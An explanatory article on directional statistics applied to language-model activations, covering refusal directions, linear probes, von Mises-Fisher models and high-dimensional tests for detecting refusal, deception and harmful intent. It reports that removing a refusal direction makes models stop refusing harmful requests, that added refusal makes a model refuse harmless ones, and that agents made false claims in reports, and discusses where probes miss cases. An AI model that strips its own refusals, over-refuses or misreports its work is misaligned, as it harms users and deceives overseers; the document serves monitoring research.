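# Directional statistics for detecting refusal, deception and harmful intent inside language models

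## What is a direction inside a language model, and how are directions summarised?

Directional statistics is the branch of statistics for data that are directions, such as compass bearings, the magnetism in a rock or the time of day on a 24-hour clock. Each observation is a point on a circle or a sphere. The ordinary formulas for averages and spread assume a straight line and can give absurd answers on a circle. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, compute with long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. Researchers often describe the signs of refusal, deception or harmful intent inside a model as directions, and some have borrowed statistical tools first developed for data such as the magnetism of lava flows.

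### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention, one component of each layer, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

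An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer and one token position. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 1,600 activations, so identifying one of them requires specifying both the layer and the position. Each activation has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that rotating this whole space and adjusting the model's weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate of an activation therefore need not mean anything. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, which is a good reason to base measurements on them.

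### Length and angle

The norm of a vector is its length, calculated with Pythagoras' theorem. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing this vector by its norm gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points the same way. Dividing an activation by its norm gives a unit activation, which keeps only the activation's direction.

Cosine similarity compares two directions by multiplying the matching coordinates of their unit vectors and adding the products (the dot product). For (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) this gives 0.6, the cosine of about 53°. Identical directions score 1, perpendicular ones 0 and opposite ones −1. For unit vectors, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so either measure can be calculated from the other. Ranking by highest similarity therefore gives the same order as ranking by shortest distance.

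Whether to drop the norm depends on the data. For text search, *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* (Sra, 2016) cites evidence that scaling document vectors to length 1 removes a bias caused by document length. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) gives a medical example where scaling loses useful information. A weak and a strong response to a treatment may have the same pattern across measurements, and scaling both to length 1 removes the difference a doctor cares about. Dropping the norm could help or hurt with activations. If harmful prompts produced longer activations than harmless ones, at the same angles, every purely directional method would miss the difference.

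### Why researchers treat concepts as directions

In 2013, researchers found that in the word vectors of an early language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented the difference between male and female. The general claim that language models represent concepts as directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it by treating an activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If this were exactly right, one could tell whether a concept is present by measuring how far the activation extends along that concept's direction.

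*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, several models represent the days of the week in a circle, with no single direction for "lateness in the week". The weak version is hard to refute but also hard to use, because a result for one concept in one model does not carry over to the next. Results also depend on how researchers define the concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear rule identified stones as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified them as "my stones" or "your stones" with 99% accuracy.

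A model has to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual explanation of how it does this, which is superposition, in which the model represents concepts as directions that are not at right angles to each other. A measurement along one direction then also picks up traces of others.

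Refusal is the best-known safety example. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models. At a given layer and token position they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

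Such a vector, rescaled to length 1, is called a difference-in-means direction. To test whether this direction affected refusal, they changed the models' activations while the models ran. When they removed the part of every activation that lay along r, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added r, the models refused harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. A difference-in-means direction that affects refusal in this way is called a refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, that different kinds of refusal yield different directions, so "the" refusal direction is a simplification.

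### Linear probes and how researchers score them

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation x by a weighted sum of its coordinates, w·x + b, and flags x when the score passes a threshold. The weights w form a vector of the same size as x, so every linear probe has a direction. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compare two ways of finding this direction. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best separate labelled examples, whereas the difference of class means is calculated without a search. In their tests on one model, logistic regression gave better detectors of deception and high-stakes situations, but the difference of means was better for steering the model's behaviour. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false belief.

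Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations while answering. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probes for detecting requests for cyberattacks performed as well as a separate language model doing the same job, with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. They also report that Google has put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini.

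A linear probe's output depends on both the length of an activation and its angle to the probe's direction. The dot product w·x equals the norm of the probe's weight vector w, times the norm of the activation x, times the cosine of the angle between them. Doubling the length of an activation without changing its direction therefore doubles w·x. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle, so the two measures can give different answers about which of two activations looks more suspicious.

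AUROC, the most common measure of how well a detector works, is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case (say, a deceptive answer) above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require a threshold. A detector in use does need one, and most of what it screens will be harmless. With a 1% false alarm rate, a million harmless messages would produce 10,000 false alarms. A stricter measure is therefore the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR), which is the share of positive cases a detector catches when its threshold lets 1% of negative cases raise a false alarm. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) relies on AUROC to study lie detection but acknowledges that a lie detector in real use would have to meet a strict limit on false positives.

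A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps under various pressures, and a judge model compared the agents' reports with what had happened. They trained a linear probe to pick out the runs with false claims. On 37 such runs and 295 others, its AUROC was 0.979, but at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them. Because a run has many turns, the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm can be well above 1%, even at the strictest of these thresholds.

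### Averaging angles

A classic problem in directional statistics is that the ordinary average of two directions can be misleading. The compass bearings 2° and 358° both point almost due north, but their ordinary average is 180°, which is due south. This happens because the numerical scale breaks at north, so it places the two bearings far apart when they are only 4° apart on the compass.

This problem also occurs in real data. Kulkarni used 24 hourly wind directions from New York's JFK Airport on a January day in 2013. The ordinary average of the same readings was 232.5° when north was written as 360° and 82.5° when it was written as 0°.

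The cure is to average arrows instead of angles. Turn each angle into an arrow of length 1, whose horizontal coordinate is the cosine of the angle and whose vertical coordinate is the sine. Average the coordinates, then look at where the average arrow points. Here is the sum for four angles on either side of 0°:

| Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 340° | 0.940 | −0.342 |
| 350° | 0.985 | −0.174 |
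| 10° | 0.985 | 0.174 |
| 40° | 0.766 | 0.643 |
| Average | 0.919 | 0.075 |

The mean direction of a set of unit vectors is their average, rescaled to length 1. Here the average arrow is (0.919, 0.075), so the mean direction points at 4.7°. The ordinary average of the four angles is 185°.

The length of the average arrow before rescaling, called the mean resultant length or R̄, measures how closely the directions agree. Here it is √(0.919² + 0.075²) = 0.92. R̄ is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. It is 0.999 for 2° and 358°, and 0.94 for the JFK winds, whose mean direction was 6.3°. The Rayleigh test uses R̄ to check whether a set of directions is spread uniformly or concentrated around one direction.

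A low R̄ is ambiguous, though, because two tight, opposite clusters can give the same value as directions with no pattern. The bearings 0° and 180° cancel exactly, so R̄ is 0 and there is no mean direction; any mean direction that software prints in this case is rounding error. Four bearings spread evenly at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° also give an R̄ of 0.

### From the circle to the sphere

The statistician Ronald Fisher extended these ideas to the sphere in a 1953 paper. Mardia (2024) recounts in *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds* that geologists measuring the magnetism in Icelandic lava flows had found two groups of measurements, one along the earth's present magnetic field and one against it, which suggested that the field had once reversed. They needed a way to test such groupings, and Fisher went back to notes from the 1920s.

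The same calculation works for unit vectors with any number of coordinates, whether three or 4,000. Averaging each coordinate gives a vector whose length is R̄, and rescaling that vector to length 1 gives the mean direction. For example, the three perpendicular unit vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) average to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so R̄ is 0.58.

R̄ measures how strongly a model's unit-length activations share a common direction instead of spreading evenly. This tendency, called anisotropy, complicates safety work because two unrelated prompts can still have similar activations.

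A mean direction is the centre of one group of unit vectors, whereas a difference-in-means direction runs from one group's centre to another's. Researchers usually compute the second from activations at their full length, so longer activations have more influence on each group's centre. For example, the plain average of the vectors (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which points at about 6° because the long vector dominates. Their mean direction is 45°, because both vectors are first scaled to unit length and so count equally. If a few activations in a class are much longer than the rest, the two methods can give quite different centres for the same data.

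### The von Mises-Fisher distribution

Summaries such as R̄ describe a sample. To judge how surprising a new activation is, one needs a probability model, and on a sphere the simplest bell-shaped one is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, or vMF. Its density at a unit vector x is

f(x) = C(κ) exp(κ μᵀx)

Here μ is the mean direction, a unit vector that marks the peak. The term μᵀx is the dot product of μ and x, which for unit vectors is their cosine similarity. The number κ, the concentration, is zero or more and controls how tightly vectors gather around μ. C(κ) is whatever constant makes the total probability 1. In p dimensions it is

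C(κ) = κ^(p/2 − 1) / [(2π)^(p/2) I_(p/2 − 1)(κ)]

where I is a modified Bessel function, a standard function with no simple formula in general. In three dimensions the expression shrinks to κ / (4π sinh κ).

When κ = 0 the exponential is 1 everywhere. The distribution is uniform over the sphere and μ has no effect. As κ grows, probability drains away from the far side and piles up around μ. Close to the peak, at a small angle δ (in radians), cos δ is about 1 − δ²/2, so the density falls off like exp(−κδ²/2). That is the familiar normal curve with variance 1/κ. At κ = 100 its standard deviation is 0.1 radians, or just under 6°. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the formula gives these values:

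| κ | Share of vectors within 30° of μ | Angle from μ that contains half of them | R̄ of a very large sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 90° | 0 |
| 1 | 14.5% | 64° | 0.31 |
| 10 | 73.8% | 21° | 0.90 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 7° | 0.99 |

The table's values do not apply to spaces with more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, κ = 100 gives an R̄ of only about 0.02, so κ is hard to interpret without knowing the number of dimensions. The best estimate of μ is the sample's mean direction, which is easy to compute. Estimating κ is harder because it requires solving an equation in R̄ that contains Bessel functions.

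The vMF is also inflexible, because its density depends only on the angle between x and μ. Vectors at the same angle from μ are equally likely, whichever direction they deviate in. The vMF is the counterpart of a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, so it does not fit a long, thin cloud of activations.

### Directions and axes

Some data have an orientation but no preferred end. For example, a brain fibre that runs north to south also runs south to north. Such data are called axes, which are lines through the origin, so v and −v represent the same axis. Treating axes as directions can hide the signal. Kulkarni gives the example of six orientations, 10°, 190°, 12°, 192°, 8° and 188°. Treated as directions, they cancel and the mean resultant length R̄ is 0, even though as axes they all lie within 2° of 10°.

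The opposite mistake, treating directions as axes, is just as serious. If the geologists had treated Icelandic magnetism as axes, they could not have distinguished the lavas that pointed against today's field from those that pointed along it, and they would have lost the evidence for a reversal.

With language models it is easy to slip between directions and axes, because the same vector can serve as either. Arditi and colleagues use a refusal vector r as a direction when they add it to an activation. Its sign matters there, because adding r brings on refusal and −r points the other way. They use r as an axis when they remove the activation's component along it, since r and −r then give the same result.

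A principal component is an axis, a line with no preferred end. The first principal component of a set of activations is the line along which they vary most, and software returns either end arbitrarily. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) describes a detector that computes this line from safe prompts alone and flags new prompts by how far their activations deviate from it in direction. An angle of 70° from one end of the line is 110° from the other, so anyone using such a reference has to measure always from the same end or use a score that is the same for both.

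Several distributions cover what the vMF does not:

- The Watson distribution is the simplest model for axes. It replaces μᵀx in the vMF density with its square, so that x and −x are equally likely.
- The Bingham distribution also describes axes, and allows them to spread more widely in some directions than in others.
- The Kent distribution describes directions, like the vMF, but with oval contours around the peak instead of circular ones.

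All of them are harder to fit than the vMF, mainly because of their normalising constants. Sra and Karp (2011) observe in *The Multivariate Watson Distribution* that the field developed around circles and ordinary spheres. Language model activations have far more dimensions.

It is also not obvious that directional statistics is worth the added complexity. Norms and cosine similarities take one line of code each. With μ and κ fixed, the vMF density increases with cosine similarity to μ, so a single vMF distribution ranks activations in the same order as cosine similarity does. Any advantage would have to come from other uses, perhaps measuring how tightly a group of activations clusters or comparing groups with different spreads. Do the tools of directional statistics detect signs of refusal, deception or harmful intent that cosine similarity and norms miss?

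## How are concentration and uniformity measured in thousands of dimensions?

R̄ and κ measure how tightly a group of vectors clusters, but their standard estimators and tests suit samples with many more observations than dimensions. Safety researchers often have the reverse, such as 100 prompts in 4,096 dimensions. The formulas can then give a large κ for vectors that have no direction in common.

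### Estimating κ from R̄

Take n unit vectors x₁, …, xₙ in p dimensions, and suppose they are independent draws from one vMF distribution. Maximum likelihood chooses the μ and κ that make the sample most probable. Multiplying the n densities and taking the logarithm gives

log-likelihood = n log C(κ) + κ μᵀ(x₁ + … + xₙ)

The sum in brackets is a vector of length nR̄ that points along the sample's mean direction. The second term is therefore largest when μ equals the mean direction, and it then equals nκR̄. That leaves log C(κ) + κR̄ to maximise over κ. Setting its derivative to zero gives

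A(κ) = R̄, where A(κ) = I_(p/2)(κ) / I_(p/2 − 1)(κ)

A(κ) is the average cosine similarity between μ and a vector from the distribution. It increases with κ, from 0 at κ = 0 towards 1. R̄ is the average cosine similarity between the sample's vectors and their mean direction. The maximum-likelihood estimate, κ̂, is the value of κ at which A(κ) equals R̄.

No simple formula solves this equation, and in high dimensions even evaluating it is awkward. In 4,096 dimensions, the denominator of A(κ) at κ = 100 is below 10^−2400, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Banerjee, Dhillon, Ghosh and Sra published a convenient approximation in 2005:

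κ̂ ≈ R̄(p − R̄²) / (1 − R̄²)

Jabbar, Jiang and Popov (2026), in *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution*, list two simpler approximations for special cases: pR̄ for high dimensions, and (p − 1) / (2(1 − R̄)) for tight clusters. The 2005 formula is close to the first when R̄ is small and to the second when R̄ is near 1. In three dimensions, a true κ of 10 gives an R̄ of 0.90, from which the formula estimates κ as 10.4. In thousands of dimensions its error is far below 1%. Sra refined the formula's estimate in 2012 with steps of Newton's method, which solves equations by successive approximation. This refinement makes little difference for activations, because error in R̄ itself affects the estimate much more.

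κ depends on the number of dimensions, so it is a poor measure for comparing models of different sizes. An R̄ of 0.22 corresponds to a κ of about 950 in 4,096 dimensions but about 180 in 768.

### R̄ is average cosine similarity in another form

Squaring R̄ shows where the error comes from. The squared length of the average vector is the sum of all n² dot products xᵢ·xⱼ, divided by n². In n of these products a vector meets itself, and the result is 1. The other n(n − 1) are cosine similarities between different vectors. Writing c for their average gives

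R̄² = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) c

*On high-dimensional sign tests* (Paindaveine and Verdebout, 2013) uses the same expansion to study the Rayleigh test. For a given sample size, R̄ and the mean pairwise cosine c each determine the other, so R̄ for a group of activations also gives their average cosine similarity.

That extra term creates a noise floor. If the vectors share no common direction, c is about 0 and R̄ is about 1/√n. This is why the three perpendicular vectors had an R̄ of 0.58, which is 1/√3. Random vectors in high dimensions give nearly the same result because they are nearly perpendicular. Paindaveine and Verdebout give the average squared cosine between two uniformly random vectors in p dimensions as 1/p, so in 4,096 dimensions the typical cosine is about 1/64, or 0.016.

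Ten uniformly random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an R̄ of about 0.32, and almost every such sample gives a value between 0.31 and 0.323. The approximation above then gives a κ̂ of about 1,440, although the true κ is 0. Each of the ten vectors lies about 72° from the sample's mean direction because it makes up a tenth of that average, while an eleventh random vector would lie at about 90°. A researcher who computed a mean direction from ten harmful prompts and then measured the same ten against it could mistake this gap for a property of harmful prompts.

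The floor also distorts comparisons between groups of different sizes. In *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias*, Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) used R̄ to measure how alike the token vectors within a text become as they pass through Llama-3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen-2.5 7B. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 film reviews, putting each review's key phrase at the front or at the end. R̄ was higher in later layers than in earlier ones, and higher for the rewritten reviews than for the originals. The comparison between layers uses the same tokens, so the floor doesn't change. The comparison between original and rewritten reviews is less secure because their lengths can differ. In the one example in the paper, the original has about 110 words and the rewritten versions have about 95 and 80, so the rewritten versions have a higher floor. This effect is small if R̄ is far above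 the floor, but it also raises R̄ for the rewritten versions relative to the original.

### Estimating from pairs only

The repair is to leave out the products of each vector with itself. Solving the identity for c gives

c = (nR̄² − 1) / (n − 1)

Two independent vectors from a vMF distribution each have mean A(κ)μ, so their dot product has mean A(κ)². Jabbar and colleagues explain that c is therefore an unbiased estimate of A(κ)², meaning that its errors average out to zero over many samples. To estimate κ, one replaces R̄ in the formula with √c, or sets κ to 0 if c is negative.

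The table compares the two estimates in 4,096 dimensions. The first three rows are for uniformly random vectors, and the last three are for a vMF distribution with κ = 964, for which the average cosine between two vectors is 0.05. Every entry is calculated with c set to its long-run average.

| Mean pairwise cosine c | Number of vectors | R̄ | κ estimated from R̄ | κ estimated from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
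| 0 | 10 | 0.316 | 1,439 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.100 | 414 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 130 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.381 | 1,824 | 964 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.244 | 1,062 | 964 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.226 | 974 | 964 |

With the usual estimate, ten random vectors look more concentrated than 1,000 vectors that really do cluster.

The value of c varies from sample to sample, and taking the square root magnifies this variation when c is near zero. For ten random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of c is about 0.0023. A sample one standard deviation above zero gives a κ of about 200. This is much closer to the true value of zero than 1,440 is, but a researcher who reported it without an error bar would still be claiming concentration that doesn't exist.

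### Why κ has no unbiased estimate

Statisticians had long known that the maximum-likelihood estimate of κ is too high on average. Jabbar and colleagues proved that no estimator of κ is unbiased, whatever the number of dimensions or the sample size.

Their argument that κ has no unbiased estimator combines κ and μ into one vector, κμ, whose length is κ. An estimator's expected value is a smooth function of this vector, even at the origin, where the distribution is uniform. If the estimator is averaged over all rotations of the data, its expected value depends only on the vector's length. Along a straight line through the origin, that length is |t|, where t is the signed distance from the origin. An unbiased estimator of κ would therefore need an expected value of |t|, which is not smooth because it has a sharp corner at zero.

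The graph of t² has no corner, so this argument does not rule out an unbiased estimate of κ². Jabbar and colleagues write κ² as a series in A(κ)²:

κ² = p² A(κ)² + (2p³/(p + 2)) A(κ)⁴ + …

The mean pairwise cosine is an unbiased estimate of A(κ)². Multiplying the cosines of two pairs that share no vector, and averaging over all such choices, gives an unbiased estimate of A(κ)⁴. Higher powers are estimated the same way with more pairs. The series for κ² has infinitely many terms, however, and a finite sample can be used to estimate only some of them. The resulting estimator is therefore unbiased for the sum of the first few terms, not for κ² itself.

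In simulations with 20 vectors on a circle and a true κ² of 1, the square of the maximum-likelihood estimate was 40% too high on average. The pairs-only method was 13% too high, and a version of the new estimator with five terms was within 1%. The five-term version's individual estimates still had a standard deviation of 90% of the true value, so removing the bias did little to make any single estimate more accurate. In 100 dimensions with the same κ², every method performed poorly at sample sizes up to 100.

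Jabbar and colleagues also applied the estimator, cut to three terms, to clusters of word vectors in 100 dimensions. For a cluster of 446 words, it gave 9,256, while the squared maximum-likelihood estimate was 11,442. They took the gap as a sign that maximum likelihood was wrong, but nearly all of it comes from stopping the series after three terms, which at this concentration leaves out almost a fifth of the total. With 446 vectors the 1/n term is only 0.002, and removing it lowers 11,442 to about 11,350. For activations, it is probably simplest to report c, including any negative values, instead of κ.

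Neither correction addresses stray vectors. *Robust estimation of location and concentration parameters for the von Mises-Fisher distribution* (2012) discusses how maximum likelihood lacks robustness and proposes two families of alternatives that estimate μ and κ together.

### The Rayleigh test in high dimensions

The Rayleigh test checks whether the vectors could have come from a uniform distribution, which an estimate of concentration alone does not settle. Its statistic is npR̄². If the distribution is uniform and n is large compared with p, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, which has mean p and variance 2p. The test rejects uniformity when the statistic is improbably large for that distribution.

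With 100 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, n is not large compared with p, so the classical justification fails. Paindaveine and Verdebout supplied a new one. They subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation:

Z = (npR̄² − p) / √(2p) = (n − 1) √(p/2) c

Under uniformity, Z approaches a standard normal distribution as n and p both grow, whatever their ratio. The second form follows from the identity for R̄² and shows that the Rayleigh test checks whether the mean pairwise cosine is above zero.

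They also ran simulations with samples of 30, 200 and 1,000 vectors in up to 1,000 dimensions to compare the accuracy of thresholds from the normal and chi-square distributions. Except in the smallest samples, the chi-square threshold was more accurate, and the normal one rejected uniformity too often. The choice barely matters in 4,096 dimensions, where the 5% threshold for npR̄² is about 4,246 with chi-square and about 4,245 with the normal.

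With n = 100 and p = 4,096, the multiplier (n − 1)√(p/2) is about 4,480. The test rejects uniformity at the 5% level when Z exceeds about 1.65, so a mean pairwise cosine of 0.0004 is enough, which is an average angle of 89.98° instead of 90°. The corresponding R̄ is 0.102, compared with a noise floor of 0.100. With 1,000 vectors, a mean cosine of 0.00004 is enough to reject.

Rejecting uniformity therefore gives little information about the size of the effect. Even a mean pairwise cosine of 0.0004 could be useful if activations were otherwise uniform. It corresponds to a κ of about 79, at which a detector given μ could separate such vectors from uniform ones with an AUROC of about 0.8. But activations are anisotropic, and if their mean pairwise cosine were 0.3, Z would be over 1,300 and the test would reject uniformity as decisively for harmless prompts as for harmful ones.

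Vectors can also fail the test without sharing a direction. If they are uniform within a 410-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional space, their pairwise cosines still average zero but vary about three times as much as the test assumes, so the test would reject uniformity about 30% of the time instead of 5%.

### Fixing the direction in advance

The Rayleigh test uses no prior knowledge of where the vectors might point. Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2015), in *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives*, worked out how much sensitivity this loses. When the direction is unknown, the smallest κ detectable by tests whose result does not change when all the data rotate together is of the order of p^(3/4)/√n. The Rayleigh test achieves this against vMF data. When the researcher fixes a direction θ beforehand, the order falls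 to √(p/n). The best test then averages the cosine similarities with θ, multiplies the average by √(np) and rejects uniformity if the result is above 1.65.

In 4,096 dimensions, the Rayleigh test needs a concentration eight times as high as the fixed-direction test does, apart from constants. By the paper's formulas, with 100 vectors, the Rayleigh test has an even chance of detecting a κ of 78, and the fixed-direction test has an even chance of detecting a κ of 10.5. The paper's simulations, which used 30 to 400 vectors in 30 to 400 dimensions, matched the theory closely. In this setting, plain cosine similarity to a direction chosen in advance can detect weaker concentration than the more elaborate Rayleigh test.

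However, the direction θ has to come from other data. Cutting and colleagues note that replacing θ with the sample's own mean direction turns the fixed-direction statistic into the square root of the Rayleigh statistic. For uniform vectors in 4,096 dimensions, that is about √4,096 = 64, far above a threshold of 1.65, so the test would falsely detect concentration.

A related test checks whether a group's mean direction equals a given reference θ. Paindaveine and Verdebout remove each vector's component along θ, rescale the remainder to length 1 and apply the Rayleigh test in the remaining p − 1 dimensions. If θ is correct and the vectors spread evenly around it, the rescaled remainders are uniformly distributed over the directions perpendicular to θ. Like their uniformity test, this test works for any ratio of n to p.

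### Patterns that the Rayleigh test misses

The Rayleigh test relies on R̄, so it cannot detect equal and opposite clusters, which cancel out. *A unified approach to goodness-of-fit testing for spherical and hyperspherical data* (2023) simulated such clusters on an ordinary sphere, with κ = 2 in each. At the 5% level, the test rejected uniformity in 6% of samples, barely above the 5% expected for uniform data.

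The Bingham test, which averages the squares of the pairwise cosines and compares the result with 1/p, rejected uniformity in 63% of samples. For a single cluster with κ = 1, the order reversed, with Rayleigh rejecting uniformity in 93% of samples and Bingham in 9%. Opposite clusters can easily arise with activations, because subtracting the overall mean from equal numbers of harmful and harmless activations puts the two groups on opposite sides of the origin.

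The Rayleigh and Bingham tests are both Sobolev tests, which break a distribution on the sphere into patterns of increasing complexity. Rayleigh uses only the first level of patterns and Bingham only the second. *Addressing parity blindness of data-driven Sobolev tests on the hypersphere* (2026) points out that any Sobolev test that uses a finite number of levels will miss some kinds of non-uniformity.

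Jiang and Pham (2025), in *Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres*, avoid the choice of level by using the whole distribution of pairwise cosines. They prove that only uniformly distributed vectors produce the cosine distribution expected under uniformity, so any departure from uniformity changes that distribution. For every value t, their test compares the share of pairs with a cosine below t with the share expected under uniformity, and takes the largest gap as its statistic. With 100 vectors in high dimensions, a gap of about two percentage points is enough to reject uniformity at the 5% level. They show that the test detects vMF clusters, opposite clusters and vectors confined to a slice of the space at the best achievable rate in each case. For safety work, it shares the other tests' weakness that uniformity is seldom a realistic description of activations.

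### Comparing two groups

A more useful comparison is between harmful and harmless prompts, or between true and false answers. The two groups may differ in mean direction, concentration or both.

Ley, Swan and Verdebout (2012), in *Efficient ANOVA for directional data*, give a test of whether several groups have the same mean direction. Their motivating example comes from geology, where researchers want to know whether several sets of magnetic measurements have a common source. The test estimates one mean direction for all the data, then takes each group's average vector and removes the part along that direction. If the groups share a mean direction, the perpendicular parts that remain should be small and unrelated. The test combines them into one statistic, weighting each group according to its size and spread, and compares it with a chi-square distribution. For m groups in p dimensions,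 this distribution has (m − 1)(p − 1) degrees of freedom, or 4,095 for two groups in 4,096 dimensions.

The groups may have different concentrations and don't need to follow a vMF distribution. But the vectors must be independent, and activations from tokens in the same text are not. Each group must also be rotationally symmetric, meaning the density depends only on the angle from the group's mean direction and falls as that angle grows. A long, thin cloud of activations violates this. The chi-square result also assumes that the number of dimensions stays fixed while the sample size grows, so it is not guaranteed to hold for 100 prompts in 4,096 dimensions.

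Ley and Verdebout (2013), in *Local powers of optimal one- and multi-sample tests for the concentration*, analyse tests for equal concentrations that Watamori and Jupp proposed in 2005. The tests assume that every group is vMF, so the theory does not cover other shapes. They also use each sample's mean direction in place of the true one. Ley and Verdebout prove for the one-group test that this substitution makes no difference in large samples. With few vectors and many dimensions it makes a large difference, because it brings back the noise floor. The last three rows of the table above come from a single distribution, yet ten vectors give a κ̂ of 1,824 and 1,000 vectors give 974. Comparing mean pairwise cosines, or cutting the larger group down to the size of the smaller, removes this distortion.

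### Permutation and bootstrap

A permutation test needs no formula for the null distribution. The researcher picks a measure of difference, computes it for the real groups, then shuffles the group labels many times and computes it again after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of all these results, the real one included, that are at least as large as the real one. A suitable measure for groups A and B is

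(mean cosine within A) + (mean cosine within B) − 2 × (mean cosine between A and B)

This estimates the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors. It uses only pairs of different vectors, so it has no noise floor. Ley and colleagues mention a permutation test by Wellner from 1979 and a bootstrap test by Beran and Fisher from 1998, and list slow computation as a drawback of such methods. Computation time is no longer a serious obstacle for a few hundred prompts, since the cosines need computing only once and each shuffle just regroups them.

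Shuffling labels is valid only if they would be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which means that both groups come from the same distribution. Two groups with the same mean direction but different concentrations can therefore produce a small p-value. *Nonparametric Measure-Transportation-Based Methods for Directional Data* (2022) presents a test of whether several samples share one distribution, without assuming vMF data or rotational symmetry. If a dataset contains ten rewordings of each prompt, the researcher should shuffle whole sets of rewordings instead of single prompts, because rewordings of the same prompt are not independent.

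The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement and recomputing the measure each time. It suits comparisons of concentration because it resamples each group separately and does not require equal mean directions. In high dimensions, however, it inflates R̄, because drawing with replacement produces duplicates and a vector has a cosine of 1 with its own copy. For the ten random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, R̄ is 0.32, but the bootstrap samples have an R̄ of about 0.44. The mean pairwise cosine also rises, from 0 to about 0.1, which leaving out pairs of copies corrects. Another option is the jackknife, which avoids duplicates by recomputing the measure with one vector left out at a time.

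## Can a von Mises-Fisher model detect anything that cosine similarity or length cannot?

A detector that fits one von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution to each class of prompts can do no more than a linear probe on unit-length activations. A few lines of algebra prove this and show which other directional models can do more. Length needs separate treatment because every vMF model discards it by scaling activations to unit length.

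### One class

Suppose a researcher fits a vMF to activations from harmful prompts and scores each new unit activation x by its log-density, log C(κ) + κ μᵀx. Since μᵀx is the cosine similarity between x and μ, and κ is positive, the log-density ranks prompts in the same order as cosine similarity. AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR depend only on that ranking, so they are the same for both scores. This holds even if the estimate of κ is badly wrong, because changing κ only shifts and rescales the log-densities.

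The same argument applies when a vMF is fitted to harmless prompts and low density is the warning sign. Ranking prompts by low density gives the same order as ranking them by low cosine similarity.

A fitted vMF predicts what share of the class lies beyond each angle from the mean direction, which could help in choosing a threshold. But counting held-out prompts beyond each angle gives the same information without assuming that the vMF fits.

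### Two classes

Now suppose the researcher fits one vMF to harmful prompts, with μ₁ and κ₁, and another to harmless prompts, with μ₂ and κ₂. The best score for distinguishing two known distributions is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the difference between their log-densities:

log f₁(x) − log f₂(x) = (κ₁μ₁ − κ₂μ₂)ᵀx + log C(κ₁) − log C(κ₂)

The vector κ₁μ₁ − κ₂μ₂ and the last two terms do not depend on x. If we call the vector w and the sum of those two terms b, the score becomes w·x + b, the formula for a linear probe. If harmful prompts are rarer than harmless ones, Bayes' rule only adds another constant to b. A linear probe with a bias term can therefore reproduce every classifier of this kind if it takes unit activations as input.

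When the two concentrations are equal, the constants cancel and the score is κ(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀx. The vector μ₁ − μ₂ is the difference between the two mean directions, the counterpart of a difference-in-means direction for unit-length vectors.

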